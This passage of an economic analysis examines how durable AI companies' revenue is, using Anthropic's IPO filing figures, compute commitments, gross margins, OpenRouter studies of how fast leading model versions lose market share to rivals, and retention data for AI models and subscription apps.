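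Annual net retention is also slow to show a decline. Suppose a customer spent $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, $12 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its net retention would be 900%, even though it had just cut its spending by 25%. When the starting base is this small, a rival could take a large part of a customer's work before annual net retention looked bad. Quarterly retention for customers that were already large would be much more informative. Even 110% a quarter would be impressive, because it compounds to about 146% a year.

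### Contracted revenue and promised spending

At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is revenue under signed contracts that it had not yet earned. It earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, and at that pace the contracted amount would cover about 75 days.

The contracts may run for several years, but even if Anthropic earned all $13.8 billion of its contracted revenue in the next twelve months, that would be only a fifth of a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. For a software company with annual contracts, the share is roughly half. Anthropic's contracted revenue is also growing more slowly than its sales, rising 28% from $10.8 billion at the end of June while quarterly revenue rose 47%.

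Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has warned investors that many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Customers may well stay without a commitment. Still, Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with minimum spending, and offers cheaper tokens in return. It may therefore have given some of the discounts that lowered third-quarter revenue in exchange for longer commitments.

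Customers have a good reason to resist long-term commitments. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026), Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, says "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because someone could leap ahead of everyone else. A customer who expects better products from rivals will want a large discount before giving up the freedom to switch.

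Anthropic has made much longer commitments to its own suppliers. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gives a later total of $900.9 billion. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) breaks down the earlier total by due date: $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The first year's payments are about five times Anthropic's contracted revenue and slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace.

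Anthropic isn't close to running out of money. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the first year's payments, and its operations had brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months. The danger is that customers can cut their spending within weeks, while Anthropic can't cut most of its own for years.

If customers moved 30% of their spending to a better rival, Anthropic's quarterly revenue would fall by about $5.1 billion from its third-quarter level. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, was about $2.5 billion. If it saved nothing on computing, that profit would become a loss of about $2.5 billion a quarter.

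If a rival took its customers, Anthropic could save some money, because $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute bill was for capacity under short-term commitments. Anthropic blamed the quarter's operating loss mainly on this expensive capacity and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, which would raise its margins if demand holds up but leave it with less spending to cut if customers leave.

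### What it costs to serve customers

In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute and infrastructure expense, down from $2.08 in the second. That was still about three times the 58 cents it earned in the first nine months of 2025. The expense includes research and training compute, so these ratios aren't gross margins.

Kahn does separate the two for the first half of 2026, giving $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. These add up to $12.1 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives a total compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the same six months, so it seems best not to calculate a gross margin from either of Kahn's figures.

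OpenAI's 2025 accounts allow a rough estimate of how much it spends per dollar of revenue. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Costs were about $34 billion, which Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* as nearly three dollars for every dollar of revenue. Zitron (2026) first reported the accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited documents that the Financial Times also verified.

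According to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. That leaves about $9.1 billion for everything else, including the cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of providing the service. The cost of revenue was at least $6.05 billion, because OpenAI paid Microsoft that much under this heading. If there were no other large items, OpenAI's gross margin was between about 30% and 54%.

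So OpenAI was probably not selling its services below their direct cost overall. Most of its $20.9 billion operating loss came from research and development, which cost more than its total revenue. A model company can postpone some research, but if it stops training new models, its product will soon be outdated. At least part of the cost of training therefore counts as a cost of keeping customers when judging whether revenue can survive a better rival.

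Application companies don't usually have training bills this large, but they still pay for tokens. KeyBanc Capital Markets, an investment bank, published its annual benchmark of software companies in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *AI-First Software Firms Grow Faster, But Embedded AI Leads on Margins* (2026) gives the medians for 2025. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

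| Role of AI in the company's products | ARR growth | EBITDA margin | ARR per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main product | 34% | –12% | $117,000 |
| Added to broader software | 22% | –1% | $201,000 |
| Customer-facing AI still in development | 9% | Not given | Not given |

Companies that spent more than 5% of revenue on AI had a median gross margin of 66%, compared with 78% for those that spent less than 2%. Forty-four percent of respondents were over their AI budget for the year, most often because they had used more tokens than they forecast. A seller that pays for tokens but charges customers a fixed price takes on the risk that they will use more than forecast. Companies that charged separately for AI grew faster, at a median of 27%, compared with 17% for those that did not, but KeyBanc found that charging separately had not yet led to higher net retention.

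Faster growth goes with thinner margins in these figures, but the survey doesn't show that growing faster requires thinner margins. Companies whose main product is AI are probably younger, and young software companies often lose money. High Alpha, an investor that runs its own software survey, found that among companies with $5–20 million of ARR, those founded in the AI era grew up to eight times as fast as older ones, without meaningfully lower gross margins. High Alpha groups companies by age, while KeyBanc groups them by how much they spend on AI. Many of High Alpha's older companies have presumably added AI features and pay for tokens too, so comparing by age would hide the cost that appears in KeyBanc's comparison.

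### Buying growth by selling below cost

Two hypothetical application companies sell the same coding assistant, which costs $25 a month per customer to serve. The first charges $40 a month and has 10,000 customers, so it takes in $400,000 a month and makes a gross profit of $150,000. The second charges $20 and attracts 40,000 customers. It takes in $800,000 a month, twice as much, but loses $200,000 before paying any staff.

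Investors who look only at run rate will prefer the second company, which can announce $9.6 million against the first company's $4.8 million. If the second company grows tenfold at the same price, its run rate will be $96 million and it will lose $2 million a month serving customers. If it has $12 million in the bank, that would have covered its original losses for five years but will cover the larger losses for only six months.

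Selling below cost can be a sensible investment if customers stay when the price goes up, or if the cost of serving them falls. If customers leave when the price reaches $30, most of the revenue depended on investors subsidizing the lower price. A price rise can show whether it did, if someone then tracks which existing customers keep paying.

A company with thin margins is also in a weak position when a rival launches a better product. The most obvious response is to cut prices. Suppose three companies each have $100 million of annual revenue and cut their prices by 20%. The first has a gross margin of 25%, like Bessemer's fastest-growing AI startups, and the other two have KeyBanc's median gross margins.

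| Gross margin before the cut | Gross profit before | Gross profit after, with the same usage | Usage needed to restore gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $25m | $5m | 5 times as much |
| 66% | $66m | $46m | 1.43 times as much |
| 78% | $78m | $58m | 1.34 times as much |

If *m* is the old gross margin and *d* is the price cut, both as fractions of the old price, usage has to rise to *m* ÷ (*m* – *d*) times its old level to keep gross profit the same. For a company with a 25% margin, a 25% price cut would eliminate gross profit, and no increase in usage would restore it.

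The company could instead keep its price and improve the product, but it would have to pay for the work out of the same gross profit. It could also raise more money from investors, though they may be less willing just after a rival has taken the lead. A company with a 78% margin has more time to catch up, even if its product is no better.

### Whether falling costs solve the problem

The usual reply is that these margins are temporary. Model companies keep finding ways to produce equally good answers with less computing, and they can also reuse processed text and keep their chips busier. In the example above, if the cost of serving a customer fell from $25 to $15, the company charging $20 would go from losing $5 per customer to making $5. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from 58 cents to more than $1.70 within a year, although fast sales growth contributed by spreading the cost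 of training over more revenue.

However, rivals' costs fall as well. If a competing company can also serve the customer for $15, it can charge $16, and the first company has to choose between its new profit and its customers. Anthropic's price reductions suggest that customers already receive some of the savings. A faster fall in the price of a given level of ability also helps rivals as much as it helps the leader.

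A company keeps the savings if its costs fall further than its rivals', or if customers value the product enough not to leave for a lower price. Long-term compute contracts may help Anthropic cut its costs further than its rivals, since it currently pays significantly more for short-term capacity. But if the market price of computing drops, Anthropic could be stuck paying more than a rival that waited to sign.

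Falling token costs may not make customers cheaper to serve. If the cost per token halves but a customer's agents use three times as many tokens, serving that customer costs 50% more. A company that bills by usage can pass on the extra cost, while one that charges a flat subscription has to absorb it, limit usage or raise the price. Falling costs are a good reason to expect AI companies to serve far more usage, but they give much less reason to expect today's thin-margin companies to keep the resulting profit.

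## How a better product takes a rival's share of revenue

A model company can lose business without raising its price or making its product worse, because customers compare the product with the alternatives. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how fast this happens, using weekly sales from 2024 to 2026 on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Stripe bought. They start with the logit model, which economists use to predict how buyers divide among competing products.

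The model gives each product a score that rises with capability and falls with price:

score = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other features

It then turns the scores into market shares:

share of a product = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the options

The other features include speed, how much text the model can take in, and which company made it. Buyers also have needs and tastes that nobody measures, so the product with the highest score gets the largest share but not the whole market. The coefficients θ (theta) and λ (lambda) measure how strongly buyers respond to capability and price, respectively.

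Zhang and colleagues combined dozens of sets of benchmark results into one scale of capability. Its unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models on sale differ. The best available model improved by about one standard deviation a year. Their estimate of θ is 2.74 per standard deviation, so a model that is one standard deviation better than an otherwise identical rival should have e^2.74, or about 15, times the rival's share.

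Suppose three equally good models cost the same and each have a third of the market. One company improves its model by half a standard deviation, and the other two change nothing. The improved model's e^(score) rises by a factor of e^(2.74 × 0.5), or about 3.94. Its share becomes 3.94 ÷ (3.94 + 1 + 1), or 66%, and the others fall to 1 ÷ 5.94, or about 17% each, which is about half their earlier share.

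The estimate has a standard error of 0.37, so the improved model's share could plausibly be between 58% and 74%. A bigger uncertainty is that θ may be too high. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by comparing more and less capable versions that were on sale at the same time, which overstates θ if models that do well on benchmarks are also better in ways that benchmarks miss, such as reliability. The estimate changed only slightly, to 2.88, when they controlled for anything that changed at each developer from quarter to quarter. It fell to 2.0 when they measured capability only with tests of agents, a drop they attribute to that measure being noisier.

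The shift also takes time, because buyers have to test a new model on their own work. About a third of the shift happens within three weeks and two-thirds within about two months. In the example, each losing company's share would fall from 33% to about 27% after three weeks, 21% after two months, and eventually 17%.

A losing company could try to win customers back by cutting its price. To match the improved model's score, it would need λ × ln(old price ÷ new price) to equal 1.37. The main estimate of λ, 0.69, implies a price cut of 86%. This estimate may well be too low, but even the highest value from other methods, about 2, implies a cut of 50%. A company with a 66% gross margin would lose about three-quarters of its gross profit per token after a 50% cut, and would be selling below cost after an 86% cut.

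### How fast leading versions lost share

OpenRouter's customers can buy access to models from nearly every major developer and switch between them by changing the model's name in their code. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly usage from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings, added recent data from OpenRouter itself, and multiplied tokens by list prices to estimate revenue. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers. Each version is a fixed set of trained weights sold under its own name, so its ability doesn't change while it is on sale.

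A version counted as leading if its capability on arrival was in the top tenth of everything available. Its later share of revenue was compared with its share four weeks after it first appeared, because customers were still adopting it before then. The median leading version lost half of its share within 12 weeks, three-quarters within 20, and about 96% within a year. Other ways of measuring the annual fall give 91% to 97%.

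OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the usual pattern. It reached 18% of revenue on OpenRouter, then lost share in steps as rivals released new models, and was below 1% a year after launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic presumably kept much of that business, since it also sold the replacement.

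A version could also lose share because the applications that relied on it lost users. Zhang and colleagues checked this with data on 277 applications that bought through OpenRouter. Leading versions lost about 5% of their share within each application every week, compared with about 7% across the whole marketplace. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. So the decline came from applications switching models. A new leading version typically entered an application's ten most-used models within a week.

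### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Comparing a version's sales before and after a rival's launch is rarely enough to show who took its share, because there is almost never a period without other rival launches to compare with. Zhang and colleagues looked at one flagship version from each of four developers. Each version faced between 48 and 74 launches of rival versions that were about as capable or better, which is more than one every two weeks.

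In the four weeks after such a launch, an older version's share was on average 23% lower than in the four weeks before. In the few windows with no comparable launch nearby, it also fell, by 21%. A version that loses 6% of its share every week will show a loss of about this size around any date, so the 23% drop is little evidence that the launch caused damage.

The quiet windows don't show that launches are harmless either, because customers may still have been switching to models released a month or two earlier. A fair test would need a long period without rival launches, or a group of customers who could not buy the new model.

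Zhang and colleagues also found that an older version's loss did not depend on how good the new rival was or how much share it won, although the logit model implies that a better rival should cause a larger loss. They attribute this to overlapping launches, since an eight-week window contains three comparable launches on average. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the model's prediction for a single launch untested. The three-company example is therefore best read as an illustration of how sensitive buyers seem to be, not as a forecast for the next release.

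### Who took the lost share

Zhang and colleagues tallied which products gained share each week, rather than comparing dates. As a fixed point of comparison, they used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, and they assumed that the appeal of these versions stayed constant. If the old versions' combined share falls by 5% in a week, the rest of the market must have become more attractive by about that much, and the researchers can divide the 5% among the products that gained.

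By this accounting, newer versions from rival companies took 84% of the share that a leading version lost in its first year, and newer versions from the same company took 14%. Price changes on older versions accounted for essentially none of the loss.

These percentages come from only 28 versions, and resampling them gives a range of 63% to 112% for the rivals' part. It can exceed 100% because gains in a version's own appeal can offset some of the loss. The rivals' part also depends on the fixed point. It falls to 53% when the fixed point is versions at least a year old, although no such versions existed in the first year of the data.

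The basic logit model assumes that a new Claude model draws customers from an old Claude model and from a GPT model in proportion to their shares. But a customer who has built software around one company's tools may find it easier to stay with that company. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the part taken by a company's own newer versions rose to about a third, while rivals still took 79%. Four-fifths seems a fair central estimate for the rivals' part, with a wide margin of error.

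### New versions instead of price cuts

Developers of closed models (those with private weights) changed a version's list price in only 4.8% of months. When the price of a heavily used version changed, it was as likely to rise as to fall. Yet the price of a given level of capability and speed fell by 71% a year, because new versions offered more for the money. A company with an outdated model therefore tended to lose sales rather than cut its price.

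*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, far more than the roughly twelvefold fall that a 71% annual decline would produce. Much of the difference probably arises because Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each level of ability, while Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to the models that customers used most.

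Many customers don't buy the cheapest model that scores well enough. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, but closed models still processed most of the tokens. The average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 as customers switched to better models. This helps explain how the price of a given level of capability could collapse while Anthropic's average price per token fell only slightly in the third quarter of 2026.

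Demirer and colleagues also estimated how usage responds to price by comparing companies that host the same open-source model. A 10% lower price was associated with about 12% more tokens, so revenue hardly changed. Some of those extra tokens must have come from other hosts. If every company cut prices at once, usage would probably rise by less in the short run, and total revenue would fall.

### Programming, role-play and translation

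How quickly a version becomes outdated depends on what it is used for. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis for each, and the table shows seven. The half-life is the time a leading version takes to lose half its share of the tokens in that use, and the last column gives θ.

| Use | Share of tokens | Half-life | Response to capability (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
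| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 2.1 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.2 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decay found | 1.8 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 1.6 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 0.5 |

Programmers respond most to capability and abandon old versions fastest. A coding agent that makes a mistake halfway through a long task can waste all the work that follows, so even a modest improvement may be worth switching for. Programmers can also easily see whether the code runs. In role-play, where people chat with an invented character, users may prefer a familiar style to a higher benchmark score, and a leading version takes about seven months to lose half of its share.

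The logit model also predicts how fast each half-life should be. A version's share should shrink at a rate of

θ × (1 − its share) × the yearly improvement in competing models

With a θ of 2.74, a share of 1.6% and an improvement of 1.03 standard deviations a year, the predicted decay rate is 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03, or about 2.78 a year. The version would keep e^(−2.78), or about 6%, of its share after a year. Across the twelve uses, the predicted rates match the measured ones well on average. This match is the best evidence for the model, because Zhang and colleagues did not fit the formula to the decay it predicts.

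Translation is the clear exception. The formula predicts a half-life of about 22 weeks, but leading versions lost no share in their first year. Zhang and colleagues explain that customers were still adopting these versions for most of that year, which hid any later decline. Models more than a year old process 12% of translation tokens, compared with 0.2% of programming tokens.

Customers may also have little reason to upgrade once a model translates well enough. Demirer and colleagues found that translation used the weakest models of any category in late 2025, at an average of $0.17 per million tokens sent. A company with customers like these would be safer from a better rival but would earn very little from each of them.

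### Whether the rivals' customers left

Earlier studies of OpenRouter seem to contradict the finding that rivals take four-fifths of the lost share. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined three launches in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, but usage of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became the most used model in the comparison, with no visible drop in usage of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew fast without an obvious effect on its competitors.

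Demirer and colleagues extended this work to six launches on OpenRouter and found much the same. In the most striking case, Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI, won a huge share within a week of its release in August 2025. xAI had made deals with coding applications and subsidised the price, and at least one application offered the model free. Yet usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the best coding model at the time, stayed on its earlier trend. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* sums up this research as showing that demand for a new model rarely comes from other companies' users.

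Most of the contradiction disappears once we separate share from usage. Suppose customers send 100 billion tokens a week through a marketplace, 40 billion of them to Claude. A rival then launches a cheap coding model, and customers use it for 60 billion tokens a week of new work. Claude still processes 40 billion tokens, but its share has fallen from 40% to 25%. Fradkin would correctly find a larger market and no loss for Claude, and Zhang and colleagues would correctly find that the rival had taken three-eighths of Claude's share.

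The studies also cover different lengths of time. Demirer and colleagues plotted usage for 20 days before and after each launch, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the effect arrives that quickly. The 20-day charts would not show the departure of customers who left after two months of testing.

Market growth can also hide losses. Daily usage on OpenRouter rose from around 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025. In a market growing this fast, a model whose usage stays level may be losing work it would otherwise have won. Demirer and colleagues saw usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model flatten while usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew. The first two models may have lost work to a rival, but someone looking only for a sudden drop in usage would miss it.

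The data on individual applications don't show whether rivals take existing work or only new work. Claude's share of an application's work falls if the application moves existing work to Grok, but it also falls if the application leaves that work with Claude and sends all its new work to Grok. Fradkin also warns that his method assumes nothing else important happened around each launch, which is hard to believe when comparable models arrive every two weeks. Rivals probably take much of a leading company's potential growth, but it remains unclear how much of its existing revenue they take.

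### Losing share while revenue holds up

Among leading versions still on sale after a year, the median version earned only 8% less than it had four weeks after its arrival. It had lost more than 90% of its share of the marketplace's revenue, but that revenue had grown about twelvefold in the meantime.

Most companies should expect a worse result than this. It leaves out versions that developers withdrew within the year, which lost share faster. It also depends on OpenRouter's revenue growth, which was faster than that of the largest model companies. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. With no market growth, it would have fallen by more than 90%.

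A run rate based on a single new model can also greatly overstate what that model will earn. Zhang and colleagues divided each closed-model developer's reported revenue among its model versions according to their shares on OpenRouter. Over its whole life, the median version earned about 0.41 times its annualised revenue at four weeks. A version that reached a $1 billion run rate a month after launch would therefore bring in about $410 million in total, and the company would need new versions to earn the rest.

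### Versions and companies

A model company usually has its next version ready long before the old one is worthless. It also carries over data, training methods and experienced staff, which keep their value much longer than any one version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that after a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading companies, the developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 39% to 50% a year, while a single version's share of revenue shrinks by 96% a year. They found no measurable decline within a year in the extra revenue from such a release, though that estimate is very imprecise.

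Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even though its individual model versions were replaced. Its share of revenue still swung between a third and two-thirds. A company can evidently stay in first place through many rival launches while its share halves.

The leader in usage changed more often than the leader in revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each processed the most tokens at some point in 2025. Prices explain much of the difference. In Fradkin's data from early 2025, the average price per million tokens sent was $3.81 for Anthropic's models and $0.17 for Google's, many of which were free. At those prices, Google would need about 22 times as many tokens as Anthropic to earn the same amount. Charts of token usage, which are the easiest to find, can therefore show a company losing its lead while it still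 earns the most revenue.

A company keeps this protection only if it continues to release better models. Under the logit model, if a developer with 27% of the market stopped releasing new versions, it would lose share at a rate of about 87% a year. Even if every closed-model developer stopped at once, each would lose share to improving open models at a rate of about 41% a year. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of what companies spend on new versions replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete.

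### How typical OpenRouter's customers are

OpenRouter makes switching between models easy, and it attracts developers who want that option. Its data leaves out large businesses with negotiated contracts and subscribers to products such as ChatGPT. Businesses that have tested a model carefully and built it into their systems will probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

When OpenAI changes the default model in ChatGPT, most users move to the new version at once, so the old version may lose its traffic even faster than it would on OpenRouter. But subscribers still pay OpenAI. Even if the 96% figure describes these versions well, it doesn't measure how much revenue OpenAI would lose to a better rival.

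Even customers who can switch easily often rely on one model at a time. Fradkin found that four popular applications each used a mix of models (multi-homing), but these were among the largest applications on OpenRouter, and smaller ones more often use just one. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data.

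Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. One model still accounted for more than 90% of usage at most of those firms, which suggests they were only trying out the others. If such a firm switches to another supplier's model as its main one, the old supplier could lose nearly all of the firm's spending, even if the firm remains a customer.

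## How long customers stay with AI products

A customer that moves most of its work to a rival can still count as retained, depending on how its original supplier measures retention. Customer retention is the share of a starting group of customers that still pays anything. Activity retention is the share that still uses the product. Revenue retention compares what the group pays now with what it paid at the start.

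The table follows 100 hypothetical companies that all begin paying for the same coding assistant in January. Analysts call such a group a cohort.

| Months since the start | Companies still paying | Companies that used it that month | Paid by the whole group that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | $92,000 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | $95,000 |
| 6 | 75 | 42 | $110,000 |
| 12 | 72 | 40 | $130,000 |

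After a year, customer retention is 72%, activity retention is 40% and net revenue retention is 130%. Investors who saw only the 130% would not know that at least 32 companies are paying for a tool nobody there opened that month, or that some heavy users have increased their spending enough to make up for the revenue lost from customers who left.

Plotting any of these columns against time gives a cohort curve. Most fall steeply and then flatten. Here, 20 companies stop paying in the first three months and only three in the last six. A curve can flatten like this even if no customer becomes more loyal. Suppose half the cohort is only experimenting, and half of the remaining experimenters leave each month, while other customers leave at 2% a month. The seller keeps 74% of its customers in the first month and about 96% of those remaining in the sixth, because most of the experimenters have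 already left.

A flat retention curve is also weak evidence of how customers would respond to a future rival. The remaining customers have turned down the alternatives launched so far, but they might still switch to a much better one.

### Why a model's first users stay longer

*State of AI: An Empirical 100 Trillion Token Study with OpenRouter* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) plots cohort retention curves for individual models, grouping users by the month they first used each model. A user counts as retained in any later month when they use the model again, even after a gap. This is activity retention, so someone who sends one question counts as much as someone who spends $10,000. Three of the five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at Andreessen Horowitz.

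Most groups of new users left quickly, but a few early ones did not. About 40% of the people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in their fifth month, as were about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. Later groups left much faster. For GPT-4o mini, only the July 2024 group stayed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a group that stayed, even though Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most heavily used models on the platform.

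Aubakirova and colleagues call their explanation the "glass slipper" effect. People try each new model on problems that earlier models couldn't solve well or cheaply enough. If the new model works, they build their software and habits around it and stop looking for another. Later users have less reason to stay with any one model because several can do the same work by the time they arrive.

This may well be true of some users, but the data can't show it. The researchers had records of when people used each model and how many tokens they sent, but not the text of their requests, so they couldn't tell what a returning user was trying to do or whether an earlier model had failed at it.

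They also had no separate measure of which model was first to solve a problem. They treat a group that stays as a sign of a breakthrough, and the lack of such a group as a sign that there wasn't one, so it's hard to see what retention curve would count against the theory. GPT-4o mini is an awkward case, because OpenAI sold it as a smaller, cheaper alternative to the existing GPT-4o. It may have been the first model cheap enough for certain jobs, which the theory allows, but then almost any popular model could qualify.

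A more ordinary explanation is that people who adopt a model in its first month differ from those who come later. When Anthropic releases a new Claude model, customers with working software built on the old one can move over immediately. Many of those who arrive in later months are just trying it out. The first group would then stay longer even if the new model solved no new problems. Google had offered preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March 2025, so the June group probably included people who had been testing it for months.

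*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, by the economists Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, provides some evidence for this explanation from OpenRouter's account records up to April 2026. When established accounts tried a new model, 6.9% were still using it in the twelfth week, compared with 4.4% of less established accounts. The difference is modest, so experience alone probably doesn't explain why the early groups were loyal, though the two studies measure retention too differently to be sure.

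The OpenRouter study also had few later groups to compare, because its data end in November 2025. At most one later group of Gemini 2.5 Pro users and two of Claude 4 Sonnet users could have reached their fifth month by then. A better test would compare accounts that adopted a model at launch with equally experienced accounts that adopted it three months later. If the launch group still stayed longer, the glass slipper hypothesis would be much more convincing.

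Some DeepSeek users left and came back. Retention for the April 2025 group of DeepSeek R1 users rose around the third month, and retention for a July 2025 group using another DeepSeek model rose similarly. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better, but a price cut or a new project could also explain the rise. A supplier that counted every customer who was inactive for a month as lost would overstate how many customers it loses.

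### Twelve-week retention by company

Borri and colleagues also measured whether accounts stayed with a company, even if they switched between its models. They followed each account for twelve weeks after it first used a model from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Depending on the company, 41% to 58% of accounts came back at least once in that time, and 6% to 13% were active in the twelfth week, with Anthropic at 12.8% and Meta at 6.4%. DeepSeek kept the largest share of its accounts for the first five weeks, and Anthropic did from the sixth week on.

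These curves fall partly because of how the economists define retention. An account counts as retained in a given week if it is active in that week or any later week up to the twelfth. At the first point on the curve, an account has twelve weeks in which to be active, but at the last it has only one. If no accounts ever left but each used a model in a random quarter of all weeks, the curve would still fall from about 97% to 25%. The 12.8% is best read as the share of accounts active in one particular week, which is lower than the share that Anthropic had kept.

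Most accounts on OpenRouter are also very small. The median account was active on only three days, while the most active tenth were active on at least 47. The average account used about 55 times as many tokens as the median one, so a minority of accounts must supply most of the usage. A company that keeps an eighth of its new accounts could keep most of their revenue or lose its biggest spenders, and the account curves would be the same in either case.

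Customers seem to stay longer with companies than with models. Only about 5% of accounts that tried a given model were using it in the twelfth week, a lower share than for any of the five companies. Borri and colleagues also found that, on average, only 35% of the ten models that earned the most on OpenRouter were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten companies. It's easier for a company to stay in the top ten because there are fewer companies than models, but the gap also fits with how quickly individual versions lose share.

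In *The AI Colander*, the investor Tunguz compares these curves with other industries. He assumes that software companies keep roughly 90% of customers through the first five months and puts Facebook and Instagram near 80%. A typical mobile game keeps a few percent, and AI models fall between high single digits and about 40%. The comparison with software is unfair because a company on an annual contract still counts as a customer after five months even if it has stopped using the product, whereas an OpenRouter user has to come back to be counted.

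### Consumer apps

Subscriptions show more clearly whether customers stay, because customers have to keep paying. *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026), from the subscription software provider RevenueCat, covers more than 115,000 mobile apps. It counts an app as an AI app if AI provides its main value, as with a chatbot or an AI photo editor. The figures below are medians across apps, so a popular chatbot counts no more than a small photo editor.

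| | AI apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| Annual subscriptions retained after a year | 21.1% | 30.7% |
| Monthly subscriptions retained after a year | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Annual plans as a share of subscriptions sold | 24.0% | 41.8% |
| Monthly plans as a share of subscriptions sold | 59.8% | 26.2% |
| Revenue per paying customer in the first year | $30.16 | $21.37 |

RevenueCat says AI apps churn 30% faster than other apps. It counts an annual subscription as retained after one renewal and a monthly one after twelve. On annual plans, the share of subscribers that AI apps retain is about 31% lower, but the share they lose is only 14% higher, at 78.9% compared with 69.3%. Nearly all consumer apps lose most of their subscribers within a year, and AI apps lose somewhat more.

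AI apps also sell more monthly plans, which people drop more often. Weighting the retention rate for each type of plan by the number sold gives overall retention of about 9% for AI apps and 16% for other apps. With the same mix of plans as other apps, AI apps would retain about 11%, so the mix explains roughly a quarter of the gap. This estimate is rough because it combines medians.

Price could explain much of the rest. Across all apps, cheap annual plans retained 36% of subscriptions and expensive ones 23%. That gap is wider than the one between AI apps and other apps. AI apps earn more per customer, so many of them are probably in the expensive group. AI apps are also concentrated in photo editing and productivity, and productivity apps had the lowest annual retention of any category, at 23%. We would need to compare AI apps with other apps of the same type and price to know how much of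 the retention gap is due to AI itself.

RevenueCat found that about 20% of people who dropped a monthly plan started paying again within a year. For productivity apps, the share was 36%. The 12-month measure counts a subscriber who skipped two months as lost, so the 6.1% figure probably understates the share of people who were paying for an AI app a year after they first subscribed.

It's unclear how many subscribers leave for a better product. When Google's app store asked people why they had cancelled, 25% to 45% cited the cost, depending on the category of app, and 26% to 40% said they hadn't used the app enough. They could also answer "Found better app". Asya Paloni, of the health app Welltory, concludes that users don't leave because of better apps. But a $20 subscription may start to seem expensive because a rival offers something similar for free, and people may stop using one chatbot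 because they now use another. The survey also covers all kinds of apps, so we can't tell from it whether users of AI apps are different.

Some subscribers never decided to leave at all. Failed payments caused about 15% of cancellations in Apple's store and 32% in Google's.

### Businesses, by price and contract

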